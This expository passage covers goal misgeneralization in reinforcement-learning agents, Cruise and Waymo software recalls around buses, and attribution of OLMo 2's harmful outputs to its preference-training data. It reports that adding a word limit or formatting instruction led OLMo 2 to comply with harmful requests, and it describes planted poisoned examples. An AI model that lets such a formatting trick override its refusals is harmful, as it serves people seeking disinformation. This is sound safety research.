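In a second maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so colour outweighed shape. Either choice is a mistake only if the designer intended the other, and the training gave the agent no way to tell which was intended.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in small mazes and tested each on 276 pairs of objects. Shape tended to outweigh colour, so the preference for colour is not a general rule. The choices were also fairly consistent. The researchers used some of each agent's choices to score the objects, and for about 90% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would pick more often.

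They also found that old goals can survive retraining. Most of their agents trained on one object for 3 million steps and then on another for 3 million more. Afterwards the agents still favoured features of the first object. If the two objects shared a feature, the agent relied on it more and learned less about the second object's new feature. For example, an agent trained on a red cross and then on a red ring would rely heavily on red, and less on the ring shape than if the cross had been black.

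This result suggests that extra training may not repair a finished agent. But in these runs the second set of mazes contained only the new object, so training never penalized the agent for going for the old one. Placing coins at random is a stronger correction because the agent can still run to the right-hand end, but getting there no longer earns a reward. Nobody has shown how well this would work on an agent that already runs right, since Langosco and colleagues mixed randomly placed coins into the training of new agents.

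### Errors that keep the agent from learning better

A classifier that mistakes a gull in a forest for a woodpecker will get the same picture again with the correct label. But an agent that runs past a coin gets only a reward of zero, so it has to turn back at least once to learn that doing so would have earned 10.

Suppose an agent that runs right plays 100,000 levels, 2,000 of which have a randomly placed coin. About 1,110 of those coins lie in its path, and collecting them only reinforces running right. It runs past the other 890. If it turns back by chance for one in a hundred of these, it gets about nine examples of the behaviour the designer wants. Such accidents become rarer as the agent gets better at running right. Developers often add a small bonus for varied actions to keep these accidents happening, as Langosco and colleagues did.

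The same loop can also help correct the agent, because each time it turns back and finds a coin, it becomes more likely to turn back again, which produces more evidence. Unlike a classifier's training pictures, which stay the same while it learns, an agent's experience changes with its policy, so it is hard to predict from the share of randomly placed coins alone whether a correction will succeed.

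### Choosing levels by regret

If the levels that expose an error are rare, a training program could search for them instead of waiting for them to turn up. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, tested this on a simulated mouse. In one of their mazes the cheese is usually in the top left corner, so "go to the corner" competes with "go to the cheese". A level is revealing if an agent that pursues the wrong goal can score worse there than the best possible policy. The shortfall is called regret:

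regret = best possible expected reward in the level − the agent's expected reward in the level

Ordinary training maximises average reward. If the cheese is worth 1 and only 1% of levels are revealing, a mouse that always goes to the corner averages 0.99, so a training run that stops within 0.01 of the best score could produce this mouse. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that training can leave an agent with the wrong goal whenever the share of revealing levels is no larger than the allowed gap from the best score.

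Minimax-regret training has a different objective:

minimise, over all policies, the maximum regret over all levels

The corner-seeking mouse has a regret of 0 in ordinary levels and 1 in revealing ones. Its maximum regret is 1 however rare the revealing levels are, so it can no longer pass. Group DRO applied the same idea to labelled groups of photographs, but here the program searches for the difficult levels itself.

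A second theorem states how much this guarantees. If training brings the maximum regret within ε of its minimum, the agent's expected reward is within ε of the best on any mixture of the levels. The proof is short. A policy that can see the whole maze could in principle play every level perfectly, so the minimum is zero and the trained agent's regret is at most ε in every level. Its average regret over any mixture of levels can't be higher than that. (If the agent sees only part of the maze, the guarantee is weaker.)

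In some levels, walls cut the mouse off from the cheese. A program that chose the levels with the lowest reward for training would keep choosing these, although no policy can do better on them. A program that looks for high regret does not choose them, because their regret is zero.

The researchers compared regret-based selection with random sampling on three tasks. In the third, the mouse earns rewards only for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. Keys are scarce in ordinary levels and plentiful in revealing ones. (Langosco and colleagues had found that an agent trained with scarce keys went on collecting keys that it didn't need.)

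| Task | Wrong goal | Share of revealing levels that random sampling needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Go to the corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Go to the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Collect too many keys | About 10% |

The simpler regret method samples levels at random, estimates the regret of each and keeps those with the highest regret for training. A more flexible method also makes small random edits to the stored levels. On the task with cheese in the corner, both methods worked when 1% of levels were revealing. When given exact regret values, the flexible method worked on all three tasks at every nonzero share of revealing levels tested, down to one in 100,000.

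### When the program cannot measure regret

Calculating regret exactly requires knowing the best possible score. A short program can compute that score for a small maze, but for most tasks nobody knows it. A practical estimate of regret is the highest reward the agent has ever earned in the level minus its current average reward. If the mouse has always gone to the corner and never touched the cheese, both numbers are 0, so the estimated regret is 0 even though the true regret is 1. The program that is supposed to correct the agent's error then fails to identify the level as one where the error occurs.

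Something similar seems to have happened in the keys and chests task. Revealing levels had few chests, so the agent rarely earned a high score there by accident, and the regret estimates were too low. The flexible method with estimated regret did worse than random sampling. This is the study's most worrying result, because real tasks resemble the keys and chests task more than a maze with a known solution.

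Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, agree that existing regret estimates miss difficult levels. Their new measure and level generator together outperform earlier methods, especially in larger environments. They aimed to improve performance on new levels in general, so their results don't show whether the method also corrects wrong goals.

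*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) selects levels by learnability instead of regret. Learnability is p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate, so it is highest when the agent succeeds half the time. This makes sense for teaching skills, but a mouse that never reaches the cheese has p = 0, so the levels that expose its error most clearly score zero. Abdel Sadek and colleagues noted in 2025 that nobody had studied this kind of selection as a remedy for wrong goals.

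### What the designer still has to supply

The main objection to all these methods is that the designer must be able to produce the revealing situations. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge this assumption. In their main experiments, the edits could not turn an ordinary level into a revealing one, so the flexible method needed at least a few revealing levels in the original set. When they allowed edits that could make this change, the flexible method prevented the error even when the original set had no revealing levels.

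Letting everything in the maze move helps because the designer doesn't have to suspect the corner in particular. This is much harder to do for a delivery robot. Its simulator would need pedestrians who cross at dangerous moments, and a designer who had never thought of them would probably leave them out.

The reward also has to be correct in the unusual levels. A game can check exactly whether the mouse has reached the cheese, but other rewards, such as people's ratings of a language model's answers, are less reliable. If the reward is wrong in a rare situation, selecting levels for high regret could make the agent practise the wrong behaviour there repeatedly.

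Armstrong and colleagues had their agent explore 50 new levels with moved coins, without receiving any reward. An algorithm called ACE then produced two goals that fitted the original training, roughly "reach the end" and "get the coin", and a person could pick the right one from two pictures. After further training on that goal, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. A version that pursued both goals without human input got it in 65.42%.

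Armstrong and colleagues call the first result a more than fourfold improvement, but that figure compares gains over the crude program that moves right (16.20 points against 3.63). The agent still failed to get the coin in 28% of levels. ACE also needed those 50 levels in which the coin was somewhere other than the end, and it is proprietary, which makes the result hard for outsiders to check.

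## Robotaxis and buses: checking a software correction on the road

Researchers could test the game-playing agent on 50,000 levels with the coin wherever they liked, but a robotaxi company can't arrange thousands of encounters with real buses and children. It tests a correction in simulation and on a few staged cases, installs it on the whole fleet, and then learns from everyday driving how well the correction works in other situations.

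Cruise and Waymo, two American robotaxi companies, had to correct how their cars behaved around buses. Each filed a recall, a formal notice of a safety defect, with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car-safety regulator. Both companies had already updated the software by then, so no car went back to a garage.

### A bus whose front half was out of sight

On 23 March 2023, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco ran into the back of a city bus at about 10 mph. The collision damaged the car's front fender and injured nobody. The bus was articulated, with two sections connected by a flexible joint.

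The sequence of events comes from Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), and the explanation from Cruise's blog post *Why We Do AV Software Recalls*. The car saw both sections of the bus as it pulled out of a stop. When the bus moved into the car's lane, its rear section hid the front one. The car had identified the bus as one that could bend, so it predicted a path for the front section and treated the rear as following it. When the bus slowed down, the car braked too late because it kept relying on the predicted path of the front section, which it could no longer see, instead of the actual movement of the rear section in front of it.

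The car relied more on a prediction than on an observation. The error could occur only if the car had first detected the front section of the bus. A car that arrived a few seconds later would have detected only the rear section, and would presumably have braked when that section slowed.

Cruise installed new software on all its cars two days after the collision, but it has said little about what changed. It describes the remedy in the filing only as a new release, and in the blog post as an update to improve performance near articulated vehicles.

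Cruise reports that its tests indicate this specific error would not recur. It also used driving data and simulation to estimate how often the error could arise, and concluded that a collision required a rare combination of the car's position and speed, the front section of the bus disappearing from view, and the bus slowing within a few seconds of that. Varying the circumstances is a better check than replaying one collision, but Cruise doesn't say how many cases it simulated or make clear which software they ran on. If they ran on the old software, they show how rare the error was but don't test the repair.

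Cruise also pointed out that its cars had driven over a million miles without a human driver and had no other collision of this kind. The faulty software dated from 12 January 2023, ten weeks before the collision, so miles driven before then are irrelevant. Miles driven with no articulated bus nearby are also irrelevant.

### Waymo's cars stop, then drive on

Texas, like other states, requires drivers to stop and stay stopped for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus and then drove around it. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car came from a side street, crossed in front of the bus close to students getting off, and continued past the stop arm on the other side. A local television station broadcast a video of the incident, and NHTSA opened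 an investigation on 17 October.

The Atlanta incident prompted the school district in Austin, Texas, to review its bus-camera footage. The district's bus drivers had not reported any problem, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. On 20 November the district wrote to Waymo that it had found 19 violations since the start of the school year. In one, the car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The letter, Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while students were travelling to and from school.

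By then Waymo's engineers had identified a cause, described in the company's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo had designed its cars not to obstruct priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. Afterwards, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking it, and the car drove on to clear the path while the lights were still flashing.

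The rule about priority vehicles had been in the software before August without causing this behaviour, so tests of the earlier releases could not have revealed the danger. Similarly, the delivery robot's microphone had no influence until a developer changed something else.

The filing describes a change to how Waymo's cars respond when they predict that they are in the way, not a change to the prediction itself. After the update, a car should no longer prioritize clearing the way over staying still for a school bus with active signals. The update also included other, unspecified improvements around school buses.

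Changing the car's priorities works only if the car recognises the signals, just as the corrected delivery robot was only as reliable as its sensor.

Waymo installed the update on its cars between 5 and 17 November. It announced the recall on 5 December and filed it on 10 December. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company considered its recent fixes sufficient and would not suspend service near schools, although Austin had asked it to.

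### Violations after the update

Austin's letter reported five violations after 5 November, when Waymo had assured the district that the updates were in place. Some of the cars may not have received the correction yet, so those five don't prove that it failed. A violation on 1 December is stronger evidence, since Waymo had updated the last car two weeks earlier. Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars* quotes the school district's account that the bus had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute before the car passed. That gave the car plenty of time to detect the lights.

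The incidents may have had more than one cause from the start. In the defect covered by the recall, cars stopped or were stopping for a bus and then drove on. But Austin's transport director, Kris Hafezizadeh, said that some of the cars had not stopped at all, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports that schools there had recorded six incidents since May. Any that occurred before the August release must have had a different cause.

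In early December, Hafezizadeh offered Waymo a car park and some buses for testing. Waymo brought two cars to the four-hour session, and the district supplied seven buses from different manufacturers. In a statement to FOX 7 Austin, reported in *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, Waymo said it had collected data with the district on various light patterns and conditions and was reviewing what it had learned. It was probably referring to this session.

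Data on light patterns would help if the cars had trouble recognising active signals, which the change of priorities could not fix. But a car park has no oncoming traffic or other cars overtaking the bus, and seven buses are a small sample of a fleet of 519. Hafezizadeh said there were two or three more violations after the test.

### The assistant who answered "No"

The best-documented failure occurred in Austin on 12 January 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

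At about 7:55 on a clear morning, a school bus stopped to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus on its own side of the road. The Waymo car sent a question to a remote assistant, a person who advises the company's cars from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed. The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed.

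The car's first decision was right, but a human assistant's answer led it to reverse that decision. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. But if the car would have stayed put after a "Yes", the assistant's answer alone determined the outcome, and the change of priorities was irrelevant because the car was now treating the signals as off.

Tests therefore have to include remote assistance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the cars ask for help at one in 20 stopped school buses and that assistants answer one in 50 of these requests wrongly. The cars would then pass one stopped bus in 1,000 because of bad advice, however well the software handled the other buses. A simulation that assumed correct answers would not reveal these failures. If the company also saved the answers as labels for later training, the wrong ones would train the software to classify flashing lights as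 off.

A car that waits unnecessarily loses a minute or so, but one that wrongly drives on may hit a child, so Waymo could require two assistants to agree before a car passes a possible school bus. If their errors were independent, the rate in the example would fall from one in 1,000 to one in 50,000. The real improvement would be smaller, because both assistants would see the same pictures and might misread them in the same way.

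NHTSA had already told Waymo, in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (December 2025), to explain the role of remote assistance and the criteria for letting a car proceed past a stopped school bus.

### A learned preference or a written rule

Neither company disclosed in its filing whether a learned variable was at fault. Cruise's software predicted that the rear of a bus would follow the front. An engineer might have written that rule into the software, or a network might have learned it from buses whose rears nearly always followed their fronts. Waymo's new way of predicting other road users' intentions could have been a new network, an old one retrained on different data, or ordinary program code.

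The filings also don't show whether either remedy involved retraining. Cruise's two-day turnaround makes a hand-written change seem more likely in its case, but its engineers could have fine-tuned a network in that time, and Waymo's had several weeks.

The difference affects how long a correction lasts and how widely the company has to test it. A written rule that puts school-bus signals first stays in place until somebody changes it. If the cars learned the wrong priority from data, it could return when the company next retrains them, just as the asthma effect would return in the hospital model. Retraining can also alter decisions unrelated to buses. NHTSA has asked Waymo to describe in detail every relevant change since March 2020, and a full answer would probably settle the question.

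### Why counts need a denominator

Austin's first 19 violations came at a rate of about 1.5 a week. The total reached 24 by mid-January and 25 by about 10 February, so there were six more in nearly twelve weeks, or about one every two weeks. (Education Week (2026) gives 23 for late January, so the totals are slightly uncertain.)

This looks like an improvement of about two-thirds. But the schools closed for the winter holidays during those twelve weeks, and Waymo may have changed how many cars it had on the road in school hours. The number that matters is the failure rate:

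failure rate = violations / encounters with stopped school buses

If the cars met two-thirds fewer stopped buses after November, the same drop in violations would have occurred without any correction.

The choice of denominator can reverse a comparison with human drivers. *Intersection of Autonomous Vehicles and School Buses*, an opinion column by Jim Harris in School Transportation News, reports 25 violations by Waymo and about 8,000 by all drivers in Austin over the same months. Waymo accounts for a tiny share of the total, but the Austin area has 2.1 million vehicles and only slightly more than 100 Waymos. Harris calculates one violation for every 263 ordinary vehicles and one for every four Waymos, which makes Waymo's rate per vehicle about 65 times higher.

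Comparing rates per vehicle is unfair to Waymo, because a robotaxi works all day while most private cars are parked. NHTSA's 2025 estimates of two million miles a week and 2,000 cars give about 1,000 miles per car each week. If a private car covers 250 miles a week, the factor of 65 falls to about 16. It would fall further because many of the 2.1 million vehicles rarely go near an Austin school bus. For Waymo's rate per stopped bus to match that of human drivers, each of its cars would have to meet about 65 times as many stopped buses as the average vehicle does. That seems like a lot, but nobody outside the company can check how many they meet.

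Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, claimed in KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) that the November updates had made the cars better than human drivers in this situation. Supporting that claim would require the failure rates of Waymo's cars and human drivers at similar stops. Human drivers are a low standard for comparison. On 12 January, five of them passed the same bus that the Waymo car passed.

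NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each of its cars had encountered a stopped school bus. This is the missing denominator.

### How many clean encounters are enough

Even a perfect record leaves some doubt about the failure rate, and the doubt depends on the number of encounters. Suppose a car fails at each stopped bus with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of no failures in n encounters is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

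(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. With no failures in 100 encounters, the failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%.

As a hypothetical example, if 100 Waymos in Austin each met two stopped buses per school day, the fleet would have 1,000 encounters a week. The early rate of 1.5 violations a week would then be a failure rate of 0.15%. The last column of the table gives the chance that uncorrected cars would have no violations.

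| Encounters without a failure | 95% upper bound on failure rate | Chance of this record with no correction |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 86% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 22% |
| 2,000 | 0.15% | 5% |
| 20,000 | 0.015% | Almost zero |

A hundred passes without a failure in the car-park session would have been almost no evidence that the correction worked, because uncorrected cars would probably have passed too. Waymo would need 2,000 encounters without a failure to show any improvement with 95% confidence, and 20,000 to show that the failure rate had fallen to a tenth of its old value. In this example, 20,000 encounters would take twenty school weeks.

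Real encounters are not independent. A car that meets the same bus at the same corner every morning sees nearly the same scene each time, so 100 such mornings provide less information than 100 different stops. Every car also runs the same software, so one unusual light pattern could make them all fail. If Waymo changes the software halfway through, the earlier encounters may not apply to the new version. The rule also applies only if there are no failures; with one failure in n encounters, the bound rises to about 4.7/n.

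### The recall query

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles, to investigate whether the 2025 remedy was adequate and why incidents had continued. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, NHTSA found that most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo finished the update. Waymo said it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

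Bot Mutiny's blog post about the opening document, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), points out that the total number of incidents is not public. The total must include many that the two school districts had not announced by February. By then the districts had reported 34 between them, about 25 of which had occurred by 20 November 2025.

"Most" is also hard to interpret without knowing the period over which NHTSA counted incidents. The August release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, nine weeks before Waymo completed the update. If there were 30 incidents in those nine weeks and 40 in the next 27 weeks, most would have come after the update was complete, but the weekly rate would have fallen by more than half. A drop of that size would still be a poor result for a defect Waymo said it had corrected in every car.

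Waymo's statement about citations has the opposite weakness, because citations can miss violations. A citation requires a camera or a police officer, and then somebody has to review the evidence. Waymo's first known case, in September 2025, did not lead to one. If citations catch only half of all violations, 20,000 encounters without a citation provide about as much evidence as 10,000 known to be free of violations, and the upper bound on the violation rate doubles to 0.03%. Even so, with enough encounters, a clean record since March would be good evidence that something had improved.

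NHTSA and Waymo could both be right. The November 2025 update may have left many failures in place, and later changes may have corrected them in the spring. To find out, NHTSA would need to sort the incidents by software version and by cause, and divide each count by the number of encounters. A car that drives on to clear the way for a bus, one that misses the flashing lights and one that gets a wrong answer from an assistant each need a different correction.

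Waymo's cars have since had trouble with other signals to stop. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that on 30 November the company recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because cars had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. If the 2025 remedy was a rule about school buses, it would not have covered signals from police.

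Waymo had already issued a recall earlier in 2026 because its cars entered closed construction zones on freeways. NHTSA recorded at the time that the company was restricting freeway driving while it developed a remedy. The cars later returned to the freeways, and three drove into a closed construction zone near Burlingame, California. *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the state then banned Waymo's cars from its freeways until the company could show that they handled construction zones and emergency vehicles safely.

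## OLMo 2: tracing a harmful response to its training examples

Outsiders cannot tell whether training data caused the robotaxis' mistakes around buses, because neither company has published its data. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), unusually, released the training data and code for its language model OLMo 2, along with copies of the model saved at several stages. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) investigated why OLMo 2 answered harmful requests that it should have refused. Because of Ai2's release, they could search the data for the cause, change what they found and retrain the model.

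### A word limit that changed the answer

In Goodfire's post *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, researchers asked the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. The model refused in all 100 attempts. When the researchers added "(no more than 50 words)" to the request, it complied in 95 of 100 attempts. A copy of the model saved before preference training refused both versions of the request every time.

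A word limit does not affect whether a message is harmful, so the model was giving it too much weight. A counterfactual test that adds or removes the limit identifies the variable without input attribution. Other harmless instructions, such as a request for formal English, had a similar effect.

Most requests were less extreme than this one. The researchers measured the problem using 120 prompts from real users' conversations with chatbots, each combining a harmful request with a formatting instruction. They generated 100 responses to each prompt and had another language model, GPT-5-mini, score them for harm. OLMo 2 gave harmful responses 7.63% of the time, but almost never did so when the formatting instruction was removed. The rate was 25% for the larger version, which has 32 billion parameters. Safety tests usually pose harmful requests without formatting instructions, so they would have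 missed this.

### How compliance came to be the preferred answer

The behaviour appeared during direct preference optimization (DPO), a stage of training that uses preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one labelled "accepted" and the other "rejected". DPO adjusts the model to make the accepted response more likely relative to the rejected one:

loss = ln(1 + e^(−β × margin))

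margin = rise in ln p(accepted) − rise in ln p(rejected)

Here p is the probability that the model gives to a response, the rises are measured from the start of DPO, and β is a constant. If β is 1, the loss starts at 0.69 for every pair and falls to 0.13 when the margin reaches 2. The formula is the same whatever the responses contain, so if the accepted response helps with something harmful and the rejected one refuses, training makes refusal less likely.

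Ai2 built its 378,341 pairs automatically. It collected responses from a pool of 20 language models and had one of them, GPT-4o, grade the responses against a rubric. The response with the highest grade became the accepted one, and one picked at random from the rest became the rejected one. If one model complied with a request and another declined, the grader could easily give the first a higher grade. In one pair, a user asks for an insult in medieval English for someone called Tobi. The accepted response calls him dumber than a turnip, and the rejected one declines to help.

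The researchers describe such pairs as mislabelled, though people could reasonably disagree about the Tobi example. Other pairs have the opposite labels. In one, the accepted response refuses to write a sarcastic review of a children's television programme. Training on this data therefore reinforced both compliance and refusal. Many of the pairs that favoured compliance also contained detailed instructions about tone and format, which is probably why a word limit made the model more likely to comply.

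### From leaving out one example to influence functions

Leaving out one pair at a time and retraining would take 378,341 training runs, and the effect of a single pair would be far smaller than the chance variation between runs.

Influence functions replace the retraining with a formula:

influence = −∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(example)

L is the loss, and the gradient ∇L(example) is a list with one number for each weight in the model, showing how fast the loss on a training example would rise if that weight rose. ∇L(test) is the same list for the response under investigation. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the total training loss curves, and so how much changing the weights would raise the loss on the rest of the data. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, converts the example's gradient into how far the weights would move. The small T means the calculation multiplies the two resulting lists entry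 by entry and adds up the products. The minus sign is there because training moves weights in the direction that lowers the loss.

The result is an estimate of how much the loss on the test response would change if the example were counted one more time in training. A negative number means the example makes the response more likely.

This is easy to check on a delivery robot with only the pedestrian signal, because it has a single weight, ln 19. The gradient is −0.05 for a training case where the pedestrians were right and 0.95 for one where they were wrong. H is 1,000 × 0.95 × 0.05, or 47.5. If the pedestrians are wrong in the test case, another training case where they were wrong has an influence of −0.95 × 0.95 / 47.5 = −0.019, so it helps. One where they were right has an influence of +0.001, so it hurts slightly. The ratio of their sizes is nineteen to one, the same as simple counting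 gave.

The Hessian of a model with 7 billion weights has 7 billion rows and columns, so researchers have to approximate it. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) extended the approximation to models with up to 52 billion parameters. Some methods use less compute by leaving out H and checking whether the two gradients point in the same direction. If they do, a training step on the example also makes the test response more likely. Xiao and Aranguri adapted one such method, LESS, to compare with their own.

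### Comparing directions inside the model

Their own method uses activations, the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes text, instead of gradients. For every training pair, they ran both responses through the pre-DPO version of OLMo 2, averaged one layer's activations over each response, and subtracted the rejected response's average from the accepted response's. The difference shows which way training on the pair pushes the model.

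They represented the harmful behaviour in the same way. Another language model, Grok, wrote 8,000 harmful requests, and the researchers kept the 150 that produced harmful content only after DPO and only with a formatting instruction. For each of these, they subtracted the activations of a refusal from those of a harmful response, then averaged the 150 differences. They ranked the training pairs by how closely each pair's difference, d, matched this average, b:

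cosine similarity = (b · d) / (length of b × length of d)

A hypothetical model has two activations, one that rises with compliance and one that rises with text length. Harmful responses comply and are longer than refusals, so we set b to (4, 3), which has a magnitude of 5.

| Accepted response, compared with the rejected one | d | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Complies with a harmful request and is longer | (8, 6) | 50 / (5 × 10) = 1.00 |
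| Is longer, with a harmless prompt | (0, 5) | 15 / (5 × 5) = 0.60 |
| Refuses a harmful request, at equal length | (−3, 0) | −12 / (5 × 3) = −0.80 |

The second pair is unrelated to harm, but it scores 0.60 because harmful responses happen to be long. Real activations have thousands of dimensions, which makes large accidental overlaps less common but would also make a score of 0.60 exceptional. The highest score for any pair in the OLMo 2 data was 0.59.

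To check b, the researchers added twice its value to the activations of the pre-DPO model. The harmful response rate rose from zero to 29% for requests with a formatting instruction and hardly changed for requests without one, so b seems to capture this behaviour rather than harmfulness in general. However, they also used this check to choose the layer, and ran it on the same 120 prompts they later used to judge the correction, so those prompts were not a fully held-out test.

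### Retraining on the changed data

A high score means that a pair points in the same direction as the harmful behaviour, but the behaviour may not depend on that pair. The model may have learned the behaviour elsewhere, or the remaining pairs may teach it just as well, as the robot's microphone replaced the pedestrian signal. The score therefore only suggests a cause, which has to be tested by changing the pairs and retraining the model.

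Xiao and Aranguri either removed the pairs (filtering) or swapped the two labels in each pair (switching). After switching, a pair that had pushed the model towards compliance pushed it towards refusal. They repeated DPO from the same starting point each time, and compared their ranking with gradient similarity, with a language model that rated how toxic each response was, and with random choice. The table gives the harmful response rate after retraining. With the pairs unchanged, the rate was 7.63%.

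| How they chose the pairs | 3,000 filtered | 12,000 filtered | 30,000 filtered | 3,000 switched | 12,000 switched | 30,000 switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 6.78% | 8.18% | 6.67% | 7.68% | 5.16% | 4.96% |
| Toxicity ratings | 3.48% | 3.90% | 3.61% | 6.89% | 4.63% | 3.73% |
| Gradient similarity | 3.75% | 3.10% | 5.78% | 6.71% | 2.57% | 2.51% |
| Activation differences | 5.13% | 3.30% | 2.86% | 6.38% | 6.33% | 1.66% |

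Filtering out the 30,000 pairs with the highest activation scores cut harmful responses by 63%, and switching those pairs instead cut them by 78%. Removing 30,000 random pairs made little difference, so the top-ranked pairs included ones that contributed to the behaviour.

As a control, switching 30,000 pairs at random lowered the rate to 4.96%, a reduction about 45% as large as the one from switching the chosen pairs. The whole 78% therefore can't be credited to finding the right pairs. Random switching presumably weakens everything that DPO teaches, including this behaviour.

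The table also doesn't show a clear winner among the methods. Removing 3,000 pairs based on toxicity ratings lowered the rate to 3.48%, while reaching 2.86% with activation differences took 30,000 pairs. The researchers argue that gradient similarity gets noisier as the number of pairs grows. Its filtering results fit this explanation, but its switching results do not.

They report no repeated training runs, and removing random pairs gave rates from 6.67% to 8.18%, so differences of about one percentage point may be due to chance. Their margin of error for the unchanged model, ±0.36 points, also looks too small. Even if all 120 prompts were equally likely to produce a harmful response, 12,000 responses would give a margin of about ±0.48 points, and differences between prompts would widen it.

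### Side effects and costs

Filtering had little effect on the model's other abilities. On a test of school mathematics, accuracy was 72.5% with the original data and 72.9% after the researchers filtered 30,000 pairs. The share of harmless requests that the model refused rose slightly, from 6.8% to 9.2%.

Switching the labels on the 30,000 chosen pairs lowered mathematics accuracy to 68.2% and raised refusals of harmless requests to 11.2%. Random switching had almost the same effect (68.5% and 10.8%). If all the chosen pairs had been labelled wrongly, switching them should have improved the data. The similar losses suggest that many of the labels were right, and that the bad pairs in the ranking ended well before the 30,000th. A developer who wanted to switch labels would do better to have someone read the pairs first and switch only the wrong ones.

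Ranking all the pairs cost about $30 with activation differences, $320 with gradient similarity and $500 with toxicity ratings. The first two figures exclude the cost of finding the 150 prompts that both methods used. To find them, the researchers took 8,000 requests, each with and without a formatting instruction, and generated 100 responses to each version from each of two copies of the model. GPT-5-mini therefore had to score 3.2 million responses, compared with about 757,000 for the toxicity ratings. At the same price per response, the scoring alone would cost about $2,100, although refusals are short and probably cheaper to score. For a single investigation, toxicity ratings may well be the cheapest method.

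### Removing whole source models

The data records which of the 20 language models wrote each response, so the researchers could also look for bad sources. About 1.9% of the accepted responses from InternLM-2.5-20B were in the 3,000 most suspicious pairs, compared with 0.8% of accepted responses overall. Removing every pair involving any of the four most over-represented models lowered the harmful response rate to 2.33%. A variant of the method scored each pair by its best match among the 150 separate differences instead of their average. It picked a slightly different four models, and removing their pairs lowered the rate to 1.17%. Mathematics accuracy was 74.2%.

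This was the largest reduction in the study, but it required removing far more data. The four excluded models had written 92,622 of the accepted responses, about a quarter of the total, and the researchers also dropped pairs in which one of the four had written the rejected response. The researchers did not compare this with removing four models at random. Removing the sources selected by toxicity ratings, which had written only about 32,000 accepted responses, lowered the rate to 3.03%.

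All these corrections concern one behaviour in one family of models. Xiao and Aranguri measured the problem in the 32-billion-parameter version but do not report retraining it. They tested the corrected models with more varied formatting instructions on only ten prompts.

### Finding bad examples without removing the behaviour

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, compared several attribution methods on data in which they had planted bad examples. Their own method uses representation gradients, which show how the model's internal activations, not its weights, would have to change to produce a given response. They joined this gradient to the activations at the end of the prompt and compared the resulting vectors by cosine similarity. In a Llama 2 model, 99.6% of the 100 examples their method ranked highest were planted harmful ones, compared with 42.5% for LESS and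 5.6% for influence functions. Their method can also identify which words in a training example match the response.

Finding planted examples is an easier test of a method than changing the model, and methods can rank differently on the two tests. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (July 2026), Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. A model trained on this mixture gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. They used each method to choose 6,000 examples to remove, then retrained the model.

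| Method | Risky examples removed | Harmful answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 18.72% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.94% |
| Influence functions | 4,249 | 12.15% |
| Activation differences | 4,058 | 6.14% |
| Trained classifier of activations | 4,583 | 2.65% |
| Language-model judge | 5,837 | 0.00% |

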